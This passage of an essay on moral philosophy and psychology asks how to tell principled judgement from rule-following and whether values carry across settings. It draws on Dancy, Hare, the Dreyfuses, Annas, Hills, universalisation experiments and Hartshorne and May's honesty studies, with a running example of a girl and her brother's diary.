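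McKeever and Ridge also have a practical argument that applies to everyone. People make exceptions for themselves without noticing. A girl who badly wants to read her brother's diary will easily persuade herself that today is different. The exception will be harder to make if she has already adopted a principle when she had nothing to gain. Dancy advises looking again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case, but when the girl looks again she will want to read the diary just as much. The pupils who out-argued their teacher about cheating easily found features of the case that suited them.

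Principles may also help people to rely on one another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* describes two imaginary people, both well-behaved. Gerry is predictable because he accepts moral principles, and Patty because she reliably judges the reasons in each case. Dancy thinks we can count on people like Patty just as we count on people to act sensibly without giving them rules for it. That works less well between strangers than between people who know each other's judgement, since strangers may agree on a simple rule about opening letters long before they agree on everything that could justify an exception.

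### Rules at the bottom

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, developed a five-step account of how adults acquire skills such as driving, flying and chess, with explicit rules at the lowest step. Their 1990 paper "What Is Morality?" applied the account to ethics. In the table, the driver is based on their example, and the girl shows how the steps might look in her case.

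| Step | The driver | The girl |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her | Never reads a diary, because that is the rule |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine | Also notices when someone turns a screen away from her |
| Competent | Decides whether speed or comfort matters more today, and drives accordingly | Decides that her brother's trust matters most, and works out what it requires |
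| Proficient | Feels that she is taking a wet bend too fast, then decides whether to brake | Sees at once that the note is different, then works out what to do |
| Expert | Has eased off the accelerator before she thinks about it | Goes straight to her brother and asks him |

The Dreyfuses also suggest what moves people to a higher stage. A competent driver has chosen her own plan, so she can't blame the rules if it goes wrong, and she feels each success and failure personally. They think this involvement teaches her to recognise kinds of situation and what to do in each, and that someone who stays detached and keeps consulting the rules will not get beyond competence. They at least propose a mechanism, which the other critics of principles don't.

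Their best-known evidence comes from chess. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers heard at about one a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, although the sums left him little attention for working out moves. This suggests that an expert can play well without much conscious calculation. But the test involved only one player and a few games, and Kaplan had spent years calculating before he could play like that.

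If ethics works in the same way, Kohlberg's highest stage is only halfway up the Dreyfuses' scale. A person who settles Heinz's dilemma by reasoning from universal principles is doing what a competent driver does. The Dreyfuses thought that Gilligan's Amy, who looked for a way through the particular situation, was closer to expertise. In their account, an expert with time to spare still asks whether her first impression fits the case, but she doesn't try to derive it from a rule.

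It is less clear that people can become experts in ethics by practice alone. A driver who takes a bend too fast finds out within seconds, but a girl who opens the note and tells her parents may never find out whether she was right to, because she is never sure whether her brother's friend was joking. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, concluded that it should be trusted only where situations follow regular patterns and people have had the chance to learn them. When William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, they found that simple formulas usually did as well as experts or better. Those studies show that experienced people can trust their intuitions more than they should, but not that rules do better in ethics, where there is rarely an outcome to check a judgement against.

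A fluent response may also be a bad one. A man raised in a feuding family is sure at once that he must avenge his brother's death, and he feels fully involved. He looks like an expert by every description the Dreyfuses give, but what he does is wrong.

### Explaining oneself

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas agrees that virtue is like a practical skill but denies that experts do without reasons. She distinguishes a skill from a routine, such as driving the same way to work every day, which a person can repeat without improving. An apprentice electrician who only copies where his teacher puts the wires will not know what to do in a house with a different layout. He has to learn why the wires go where they do, so his teacher has to explain it, and he can then explain it to others.

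Annas doesn't require experts to rehearse their reasons before they act. A good pianist doesn't think about each key she presses, but her playing still depends on what she has learned, and she can change how she plays a passage when she finds a fault in it. Similarly, the girl could go straight to her brother without deliberating and later explain what worried her about the note. Her explanation at fifteen would then be part of her maturity, whereas for the Dreyfuses it might mean that she hasn't fully matured.

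But many experts explain themselves badly. A footballer may bend a free kick round a wall of defenders and be unable to say anything useful about how he did it. Annas can answer that virtue resembles only those skills that people teach by giving reasons, but then she has chosen the skills to fit, and the comparison no longer shows that moral experts must be articulate. A better reason to expect them to be articulate is that they can owe other people an explanation, whereas the footballer owes nobody an account of his free kick. If the girl reads her brother's note, he can fairly ask her why, and "I just saw that I should" would not satisfy him.

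She can answer him without a universal principle, by telling him what she had overheard and why she thought she couldn't wait. Annas's view therefore allows the top grade to be defined as the ability to act well and to say what in the situation called for the action, a definition most particularists could accept. The view also implies a way to teach this ability, since a parent who wants a child to give reasons has to give some herself and let the child question them.

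### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare, the British philosopher whose views Dancy set out to reverse, thought that adults need both trained rules and principled reasoning. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he imagines an archangel who knows all the facts, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias. The archangel would need no rules of thumb, because he could work out the best action every time. A "prole", at the other extreme, can't reason about morality at all and has to rely on principles others have taught him. Real people resemble each to different degrees at different times.

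Hare called the prole's way of thinking intuitive and the archangel's critical. Intuitive principles have to be simple enough to learn and firm enough to hold under temptation. People use critical thinking to select those principles and settle conflicts between them. It requires a person to imagine herself in the position of everyone affected and to ask what she could accept for all cases exactly like the one she is judging. Hare believed this leads to a form of utilitarianism, but one can accept his distinction between the two levels of thinking without accepting that conclusion.

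Hare's distinction between *universal* and *general* principles explains why he and the particularists are closer than they appear. A principle is universal if it applies to every case of the kind it describes, which it may describe in great detail. It is general if it is short and covers many cases. Critical thinking requires principles to be universal but not general, so Hare can agree that no short list of principles gets every case right. He would still teach children a short list, because they can't learn a long one.

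In one of Hare's examples, a father has promised his children a picnic when an old friend from Australia turns up for the afternoon. Two intuitive principles conflict, and he has to think critically about which matters more on this occasion. The folded note calls for the same kind of thinking. But on an ordinary afternoon, when the girl is merely curious, Hare would want her to leave the diary shut without considering the consequences. She would estimate them badly, and probably in her own favour. In that case, the mature girl and the ten-year-old both leave the diary shut for much the same reason.

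The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that the intuitive and critical levels of moral thinking don't fit together in one person. An intuitive principle protects people from temptation only if they feel that breaking it would be wrong in itself. When they think critically, they regard the principle as a useful device, and it is hard to see how they could then go on feeling bound by it. Some people seem to manage this with promises, which they would be ashamed to break even though they can explain why promising is useful. But the two attitudes still conflict, most of all for a person who has just worked out that breaking the principle would do more good this time.

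Hare defines the move most clearly. For him, a person moves up by adding critical thinking to her trained principles, so the girl doesn't leave the second grade behind when she reaches the third. She also has to know when to think critically and when to trust her training, and Hare didn't think she could learn this from philosophy. He said it depends on how far each person can rely on her own powers of thought and character, which is hard to judge at fifteen.

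## How could one tell principled judgement from well-learned rule-following?

A girl who understands why diaries are private usually behaves just like one who has only learned the rule. To tell them apart, an observer has to change something about the situation or ask for an explanation. Several philosophers and psychologists have proposed ways of doing this, mostly for other purposes, and each method can give the wrong answer.

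### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper's honesty had no moral worth, which is the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing for the right reason. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* quotes him as saying that an act has "genuine moral worth" only when someone does it "without any inclination, simply from duty".

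Arpaly (2002) says in *Moral Worth* that we are glad the shopkeeper prices fairly but feel that this is an accident, because he would cheat just as willingly if cheating paid. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to have picked up a great novel.

One could test the shopkeeper by sending in a tourist who can't count the local coins and will never come back. If he overcharges her, profit was his motive. If he doesn't, he may be honest on principle, but he may also be afraid of God, or find it less trouble to charge everyone the same. Ruling out each of these would take another test, so it is easier to expose a bad motive than to confirm a good one.

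### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers also disagree about which motives deserve moral credit. They often discuss an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has been brought up to think that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, he says it is a white man and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

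Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is moved by Jim's being a person and a friend, and Jim's being a person makes it right to help him. Julia Markovits (2010) similarly holds that an action has moral worth if someone does it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't believe it is right.

This would also give credit to people who do the right thing by luck. Barbara Herman imagined someone who, out of kindness, helps a man struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, but the man is a thief. On other nights the same kindness would have led to the right action, but only because nobody was robbing a museum. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, Sliwa (2016) therefore requires moral knowledge as well as a good motive. On her view, Huck earns credit only if he somehow knew he was acting rightly, even if he told himself otherwise.

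Readers of Twain can defend either answer to whether Huck acts on principle when he helps Jim. James Montmarquet denied that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that argument. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* claims that Huck does act from duty, because he is implicitly committed to treating people as Kant thought we should. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, asks whether philosophers have found the right motive in the story. It would help to know whether Huck would have lied for a runaway he disliked. If not, he was loyal to Jim but had not grasped much about slavery.

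Neither Sliwa's nor Arpaly's account of moral worth picks out principled judgement. A ten-year-old who knows only from her mother that reading other people's diaries is wrong, and leaves her brother's diary closed for that reason, can meet Sliwa's condition. Huck meets Arpaly's, although he couldn't explain what is wrong with returning Jim.

The dispute suggests a useful question about what the girl would do if her mother said that reading diaries was fine. A girl who depended on her mother's word would read her brother's diary, while one who cared about his privacy would not. Turiel asked four-year-olds a similar question about hitting when there is no rule against it. But a girl who had firmly internalised the rule against reading diaries would also refuse, and might be upset with her mother.

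### Hills's list

Alison Hills argues in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) that a person can know why something is wrong without understanding why. The girl could take it on trust that reading the diary is wrong *because* it takes a choice away from her brother, yet be unable to use this information. Hills holds that understanding involves six abilities.

| Ability | What the girl can do |
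|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See what her mother's remark about choice has to do with the diary |
| Explain it in her own words | Tell a cousin why he shouldn't read it |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear that an exercise book contains what her brother wants to keep to himself, and conclude that she shouldn't read it |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Hear that a friend meant her messages only for certain people, and conclude that she shouldn't read them |
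| Find the reason for the conclusion | Hear that reading the diary would be wrong, and work out why |
| Find the reason for a similar conclusion | Hear that it would be wrong to repeat what she overheard through a door, and work out why |

A parent could coach her in the second and fifth abilities by teaching her one good sentence. The third, fourth and sixth are harder to coach because an examiner can test them with cases she has never met.

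The best test cases separate the reason for a rule from the situations where the rule usually applies. Suppose a girl's brother hands her his diary and asks her to check the spelling of one page, which he wants to read aloud at a wedding. The page is still part of a diary, but the reason for not reading it is gone. If she knows only the rule against reading diaries, she will refuse, or help him and feel guilty. If she didn't know the reason and guessed yes or no at random in ten such cases, her chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 1,024.

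She could also get all ten right by following the rule "ask yourself whether he would mind". To detect this, the examiner needs a case like the folded note, where he would certainly mind but reading it may still be right. Sensible people disagree about the note, so the examiner can't simply mark her answer right or wrong and has to ask which considerations she weighed against each other.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's list is too narrow to account for the importance of first-hand experience. A girl whose classmates have passed her diary round may understand privacy better, even if she can't explain it any better. Hills could reply that such an experience improves the girl's other abilities, for instance by making her notice when a friend turns a screen away. If it improved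 none of them, it would be hard to see what she had come to understand.

### Jumping the queue

An examiner's job is easier when a rule's purpose is fairly clear, as it is with queues. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) wrote 25 short stories about people who want to go to the front of a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. One has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich. The researchers recruited 407 people online, kept the 301 who passed an attention check, and asked each about one of the places. For each story, participants said whether it was all right to skip the queue. They also rated how much better or worse off various people would be, and how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same.

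The share of people who approved of skipping the queue varied gradually from story to story. Awad and colleagues conclude that people weren't applying a simple rule, such as "you may skip the queue if you don't want the main thing people are queuing for", since such a rule would have divided the stories into two groups. But this follows only if everyone has the same rule. If some people allow exceptions for emergencies and others only for dropped spoons, approval rates can vary gradually even though each person is following a simple rule.

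The rating about everyone doing the same correlated most closely with approval. People may also have learned the usual exceptions along with the rule, since deli customers have often seen someone ask for a spoon.

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, invented a video game to avoid exceptions that participants would already know. Eight characters queue for water, and one skips the queue. Some maps have a single well that only one character can use at a time. Others have a long stream with room for everybody, so the queue serves no purpose. Participants approved of leaving the queue in 89 per cent of trials on maps where no queue was needed, and in 28 per cent of trials on maps where one was. None of the 58 participants condemned it in every trial.

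Participants may have only minded the delay or feared that others would follow, so a second experiment kept the total time the same in every clip and told them that the other characters had already locked in their choices. Approval of leaving was still 72 per cent at the stream and 20 per cent at the well. The participants had never seen the maps before, so they can't have memorised the answers. They seem to have known what queues are for, and not only that one mustn't push in.

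### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Universalisation means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do something. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) includes "felt free to" in the question because nobody thinks it wrong to become a dentist, although society would collapse if everyone became one.

They tested it with a story about a lake where twenty people fish. A new hook catches many more fish. If up to two people use it, it does no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others don't want the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided against it because they are worried about the fish. John's action has the same consequences in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76 per cent of participants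 found it acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44 per cent when everybody was.

The researchers describe such judgements with a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and U(*n*) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did. The number τ measures how strongly this outcome affects the judgement, and β measures how ready people are to disapprove regardless of it. The worse things would go with *n* users than with none, the closer the probability of approval gets to zero.

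Participants might instead have been copying the other fishermen, who had all decided not to use the hook. So in another experiment the others always refused to use it, out of loyalty to traditional methods, and only the danger to the fish varied. 93 per cent approved of John's using the hook when there was no danger, compared with 51 per cent when there was.

But most people don't seem to have universalised. When each participant judged six versions with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent approved every time and 18 per cent disapproved every time. Among the other 27 per cent, approval fell mainly when there were enough interested fishermen to destroy the fish. The 55 per cent weren't necessarily less principled, since a utilitarian would say that John harms nobody and may as well catch more fish.

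Levine and colleagues also tested 185 children aged four to eleven. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a stone for his collection from a path that the children use to walk home. In one version he is the only child who wants a stone, and in the other all the children want one but have left the stones alone to save the path. In their answers to the first story they heard, children were more likely to approve of Jimmy taking a stone when only he wanted one, and age made no clear difference. Kohlberg had thought that people reason like this only at his highest stage, and usually only after studying philosophy.

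The children's results are weaker than the adults'. Of the 180 who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer both times. Another 26 changed their answer as predicted and 11 changed it the other way, a net difference of 15 children, or 8 per cent. Some children may have felt that it was unfair to the others for Jimmy to take what they had given up. Levine and colleagues ruled out most such explanations only for adults, and they advise caution themselves. Kohlberg was also asking whether people could *justify* a judgement by universalising, which no four-year-old did here.

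*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) examined individuals' judgements in a later queueing game. Participants judged 39 maps without being told what would happen if everyone left the queue. On one map, a character raised overall welfare by pushing in, but people still condemned it, apparently because there would have been chaos if everyone had felt free to do the same. How well things would go if everyone felt free to push in helped to predict the judgements of 64 per cent of participants, and for many of them the actual harm or benefit did too.

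*How do People Universalize?* points out that it would be very complicated to work out the movements of eight people who are all trying to anticipate one another. People probably take shortcuts. On many maps, someone who only checked whether there was one narrow path to the water would give much the same answers as someone who imagined the whole scene.

Universalising is also only one way to find the point of a rule. If everyone felt free to read diaries, nobody would write them, but that isn't the main thing wrong with reading this one. Levine and colleagues make the same point about punching people. They also note that someone who universalises has to decide what to universalise. John could ask what would happen if everyone used the hook, or if everyone named John did. He needs some grasp of what matters to see that the second question is silly.

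### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to separate habits from actions done for a goal. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after eating the pellets, so that the rats no longer wanted them. Finally they gave the rats the lever again, but no pellets came out, because a rat that got another pellet could learn afresh that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A rat that presses less must be combining two things it already knows, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad, while a rat that keeps pressing as before is acting from habit.

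Adams found that rats reduced their pressing if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but not if they had earned 500. This effect of longer training has been harder to produce in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people's actions more habitual.

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, applied the distinction to moral judgement, using two methods of learning from computer science. A model-free learner values an action by how well it has turned out before. A model-based learner works out what the action will lead to this time and values that. For example, most people are reluctant to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others. On Cushman's account, they see that the result would be better, but they have learned to attach a bad value to pushing people. Crockett (2013), in *Models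 of morality*, proposed a similar account with a third system, which reacts by reflex to rewards and punishments.

In an earlier experiment, Cushman and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it. This is close to a devaluation test, because the action still felt bad without the harm. But the participants had no reason to think the pretence was wrong. Ayars (2016) objects more generally that people dislike many actions without judging them to be wrong. Cushman's theory also predicts that people whose actions met with different rewards and punishments will make different moral judgements, and she finds little evidence that they do.

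A version of the test could still help with the diary, provided that one spoils the right outcome.

| What changes | At six | At ten | At fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents will never find out | Reads it | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut |
| Her brother says anyone may read it | Leaves it shut if she still expects a scolding | Leaves it shut | Sees nothing wrong with reading it |

By the laboratory standard, the six-year-old isn't acting from habit, because she stops when there is no scolding to avoid. The ten-year-old is most like the overtrained rat.

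The second row can mislead in both directions. A fifteen-year-old may feel uneasy about opening the diary even with her brother's permission, because she has left it alone for nine years. Hare would have been glad of such a strong habit, and she can have it and still understand its purpose. So one should ask what she thinks about reading the diary as well as watch whether she opens it. Conversely, a ten-year-old might read it at once if her parents had taught her a rule with an exception for permission.

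The division between actions and outcomes also fits principles badly. The fifteen-year-old would leave her brother's diary shut even if he could never find out and would come to no harm, so she could look as if she were avoiding the action from habit. But she respects his claim to decide who reads it, so a fair test has to remove that claim as well as the harm.

### Running out of reasons

The simplest test is to ask people why they judge as they do. Kohlberg's interviewers did this, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suspected that people often judge first and look for reasons afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, he and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling. They use contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer then argued against every reason a student gave for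 condemning them.

At first 80 per cent said that what Julie and Mark did was not all right. By the end only 32 per cent said it was all right, so most of the objectors had kept their view even though the interviewer had answered all their arguments. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. The same students were dumbfounded less often about Heinz and the drug. *Moral Dumbfounding* reports a related experiment in which giving people another task to occupy their minds made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements, as one would expect if they judged first and composed their reasons separately.

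Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had better reasons than Haidt allowed. Readers needn't believe the story's assurance that no harm was done. They could also reasonably condemn the siblings for risking a good deal, even if the affair turned out well. When Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone who doubted that the affair was harmless or who had some other reason to object, 14 people were left. Three of them disapproved, only one in the stubborn way Haidt had described.

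Other researchers have since found more dumbfounding than this, partly because they count anyone who admits to having no reason. Royzman's 14 people are too few to settle how common it is. It also depends on what people are asked to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when justifying their view of a person who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying their condemnation of the act. So a girl who can't explain why reading a diary is wrong may still be able to explain what she dislikes about a sister who would do it.

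A good justification isn't necessary for principled judgement. A girl might leave the phone alone, check her brother's spelling without a qualm and worry about the note, all for the right reasons, and still explain those reasons poorly. Hills would say that she doesn't fully understand, which seems right, but she is already guided by what makes the actions right or wrong.

A good justification isn't enough to show that a girl grasps a principle, because she may have borrowed it from her mother or made it up after deciding. One can find out a little more by changing the details it depends on. If she says that her brother should choose who reads his diary, one can ask whether she may read a diary he has published, and then whether she may repeat a secret he told only her. A girl who merely repeats the sentence will soon give answers that don't fit it. Even if her answers fit, one still needs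 to check whether she acts on them, for instance by keeping the secret.

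## Do values that people learn in one setting carry over to others?

A girl who keeps her brother's secrets may still copy a classmate's answers in a spelling test. Parents usually hope that a child who learns honesty at home will be honest at school too. In the 1920s two American researchers, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, tried to find out whether children's honesty carries over from one setting to another.

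### Eleven thousand children

Hartshorne, May and colleagues (1928–1930), in *Studies in the Nature of Character*, gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one test, the researchers secretly recorded the children's answers before letting them mark their own papers with a key, so they could tell if a child had changed any. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and those who did improbably well must have peeped. Other tests took place at home, at parties and in athletic contests. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out puzzle boxes with coins in them and checked which came back with coins missing. To test for lying, they asked children afterwards whether they had cheated.

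Supervision made a great difference to cheating in an early series of tests that May gave to 245 pupils in Manhattan. Time reported that only 3 per cent cheated while teachers watched them closely, but that the cheaters took their chance when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

More surprisingly, children's honesty on one test was a poor guide to their honesty on another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, if half the children cheated on each test, about 62 per cent of those who were honest on the first would be honest on the second, compared with 38 per cent of those who cheated on the first. Correlations were much higher between tests that closely resembled each other. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn habits for specific situations and don't have a general trait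 of honesty.

Encyclopedia.com's *Moral Development* lists several other findings that support the same conclusion. Most children cheated a moderate amount, so they didn't divide into cheats and honest children. Some classes cheated a lot while apparently similar classes in the same school cheated little. Children also cheated less when cheating took more effort or carried more risk, and those who cheated in risky situations also cheated in safe ones.

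The finding about risk is a problem for Hartshorne and May because it means that the children's conduct was partly orderly. Suppose 10 per cent of children cheat on a risky test and 60 per cent on a safe one, and everyone who cheats on the risky test also cheats on the safe one. These children could differ only in how much risk they will take, yet if we record only whether each child cheated, the two tests correlate at just 0.27. So a low correlation doesn't prove that children have a separate habit for each situation. The finding doesn't show that honesty is a general trait either, since the children who never cheated may only have been the most cautious.

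### Single acts and long averages

In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the correlations between Hartshorne and May's more reliable tests. He found that a single factor could account for 35 to 43 per cent of the variation in the children's scores. He concluded that children do differ in a general tendency to be honest, although he agreed that nobody is simply honest or dishonest.

Burton's percentages are close to what one would expect from Hartshorne and May's own figure of 0.23, so they are not the refutation they may seem to be. If six tests were completely unrelated, the largest factor would account for 17 per cent of the variation, and if they all correlated at 0.23, it would account for 36 per cent. The two sides disagreed less about the data than about whether such a weak tendency should be called a trait.

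A weak tendency can still matter over many occasions. If any two acts correlate at *r*, the average of *k* acts correlates with the average of *k* others at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it works because chance influences on particular occasions, such as a headache or a careless teacher, tend to cancel out. The table starts from Hartshorne and May's 0.23 and assumes that all the acts are equally closely related.

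| Acts in the average | Correlation with the average of as many other acts | Correlation with one other act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In 1983 Philippe Rushton and his colleagues pointed out that in Hartshorne and May's own data on helpfulness, any two tests correlated at only about 0.2, but five tests combined correlated at about 0.6 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

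The last column of the table shows why both sides could feel they were right. Even an endless record of a girl's past conduct would correlate with her next act at only 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Her parents could judge fairly well how honest she will be over the next year, but not whether she will open a particular letter tonight.

It is also unclear whether what carries over is a moral value. The Encyclopedia.com article concludes that the general tendency is closer to prudence and willpower than to conscience, because intelligence, steady attention and a readiness to wait for a larger reward predicted children's honesty in a given situation about as well as their honesty in other situations did. These abilities would help a child keep whatever rules she accepts, but they would also help her plan a theft.

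### From judgement to conduct

Hartshorne and May also tested what children knew about right and wrong, and their *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* includes an article on how standards relate to behaviour. They found that children's moral knowledge had little to do with whether they cheated. But they mostly measured whether children gave the approved answers, and a child who cheats to look clever may also condemn cheating to look good. A fairer test would compare conduct with the quality of people's reasons.

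In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed studies comparing moral reasoning with behaviour in four areas: delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He concluded that the research on the whole supported a link between moral reasoning and action, though with qualifications in each area. The usual estimate since then is that reasoning accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour, a correlation of about 0.3.

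Much of the evidence concerns young offenders. *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* (Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela, 2018) combined 72 studies of nearly 10,000 young people and found a correlation of −0.34 between moral reasoning and officially recorded crime. The correlation was stronger when the young people had to give their own reasons (−0.37) than when they chose from a list (−0.26). But the researchers think studies with weaker results probably went unpublished. They also say the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Poor reasoning may lead to crime, but time in an institution with other offenders may also change how young people reason, or at least how they talk to interviewers.

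An earlier meta-analysis, covering a wide variety of behaviour, found a correlation of only 0.20 between moral reasoning and conduct. If half of a group reason well and half behave well, a correlation of this size means that 60 per cent of the better reasoners behave well, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Knowing how well someone reasons about morality therefore helps predict her conduct about as much as knowing whether she cheated on one other occasion.

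Given Hartshorne and May's figure, even a perfect measure of a person's general honesty could correlate with a single observed act at only 0.48. A correlation of 0.20 between moral reasoning and one act could then reflect a correlation of about 0.42 between moral reasoning and conduct in general. Researchers who want to know whether moral reasoning matters should therefore observe people on many occasions.

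### Moral identity

Blasi thought people often fail to act on their moral judgements because morality isn't important enough to their idea of who they are. Psychologists call this importance moral identity. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues (2019) explain how Blasi connected it with action in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education*. Suppose a girl sees her classmates passing round someone else's diary and judges that this is wrong. She still has to decide whether it is up to her to act. If being a good person is central to how she sees herself, she is more likely to feel responsible, and her wish to be consistent with herself then moves her to speak up.

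Moral identity is an attractive explanation of how values could carry over, since a girl takes her idea of herself with her from home to school. The most common questionnaire on moral identity lists nine traits, including honesty, kindness and fairness, and asks how much people want to have them. The psychologists Karl Aquino and Americus Reed, who developed it, found that moral identity predicted donations that an observer recorded, as *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure* reports.

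Moral identity predicts moral behaviour only modestly. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22, no higher than for other psychological predictors. The correlation was 0.25 when people reported both their identity and their conduct, and 0.17 when researchers observed their conduct. People who want to seem good may exaggerate both, but the small difference between these figures suggests that exaggeration doesn't fully explain the correlation.

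Moral identity is more strongly related to behaviour in research on work. *Do ethics matter?*, a meta-analysis of how readily employees help their colleagues and organisation beyond what their jobs require, reports that such helping has a correlation of 0.51 with moral identity and 0.26 with moral reasoning. But it also reports a correlation of 0.89 with "moral credentials", roughly a person's sense of having already proved that she is good. Psychological measures of different things rarely correlate so highly, so some of the questionnaires may partly measure the same thing.

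A good self-image can also make people less consistent. Someone who has just given to charity may feel that she has done her share and walk past the next collector. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, note that in experiments people sometimes follow one moral act with another and sometimes with worse behaviour. The wish for self-consistency that Blasi describes explains only the first pattern.

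Moral identity also concerns how much a person wants to be good, not whether she knows what being good requires. The man who must avenge his brother could score highly on all nine traits. A strong moral identity might help him carry his values, including the mistaken ones, into every part of his life.

Darnell and colleagues conclude that no single factor is likely to close the gap between moral judgement and conduct, and suggest studying practical wisdom as a combination of several. They compare this with a model by James Rest, in which a person has to notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what is right, care about it more than about competing aims, and carry it through. To take invented figures, if each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the person would act well only 41 per cent of the time. Perfect judgement would raise that to 51 per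 cent. Teaching people to judge better might therefore change their conduct rather little.

### What teaching changes

Schools and universities have often tried to improve moral judgement by having students discuss dilemmas. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985), in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, combined 55 studies of programmes that lasted from a few hours to a year, with participants ranging from junior high school students to adults. Dilemma discussions raised moral judgement scores by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student above roughly two-thirds of those who had no such classes. Programmes aimed at general psychological development raised scores nearly as much, while ordinary courses in the humanities and social studies had very little effect.

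All 55 studies measured the results with the Defining Issues Test, which is also about dilemmas. A student who has spent ten weeks arguing about one set of dilemmas can do better on the test by applying what she learned to similar problems. Her score doesn't show how she will act in other situations, such as whether she will return a lost purse.

Research on young offenders is a harder test, because court records show whether they reoffend. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) combined the controlled studies of programmes that aimed to improve moral judgement, often alongside social skills and anger control. The programmes improved moral judgement by 0.39 of a standard deviation, about as much as the dilemma discussions did, but their effect on reoffending was 0.03, or practically nothing.

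Only two of the studies measured both judgement and reoffending, so the two averages come mostly from different programmes and different people. They are therefore weak evidence that these young people learned to reason better and went on committing crimes. The improvement in judgement is also doubtful. It averaged 0.49 in eight studies that didn't assign participants at random, but 0.03 in the three randomised trials. With so few trials the difference could be chance, but if the randomised results are accurate, there was hardly any improvement to carry over.

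Heynen and colleagues also warn that training young offenders to control their impulses outside a moral context may simply make them more effective criminals. The doubt about what Hartshorne and May's more honest children had in common therefore matters in practice.

Trials in ordinary schools have measured conduct more directly, with mixed results. In 2010 the Social and Character Development Research Consortium, a group of American researchers, published a trial of seven school programmes in 84 elementary schools. They followed pupils from third to fifth grade and found that, on average, the programmes did not improve behaviour or social and emotional skills. The comparison schools had kept up their usual character education, so the trial shows only that the programmes added little to it. A trial of one programme, Positive Action, in 20 schools in Hawaii was more encouraging, since fifth-graders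 in schools that used it reported less violence and less drug and alcohol use. These programmes teach many things at once, including how to manage feelings and get on with others, so even a clear success wouldn't show that the children had grasped a principle.

### Whether higher grades carry further

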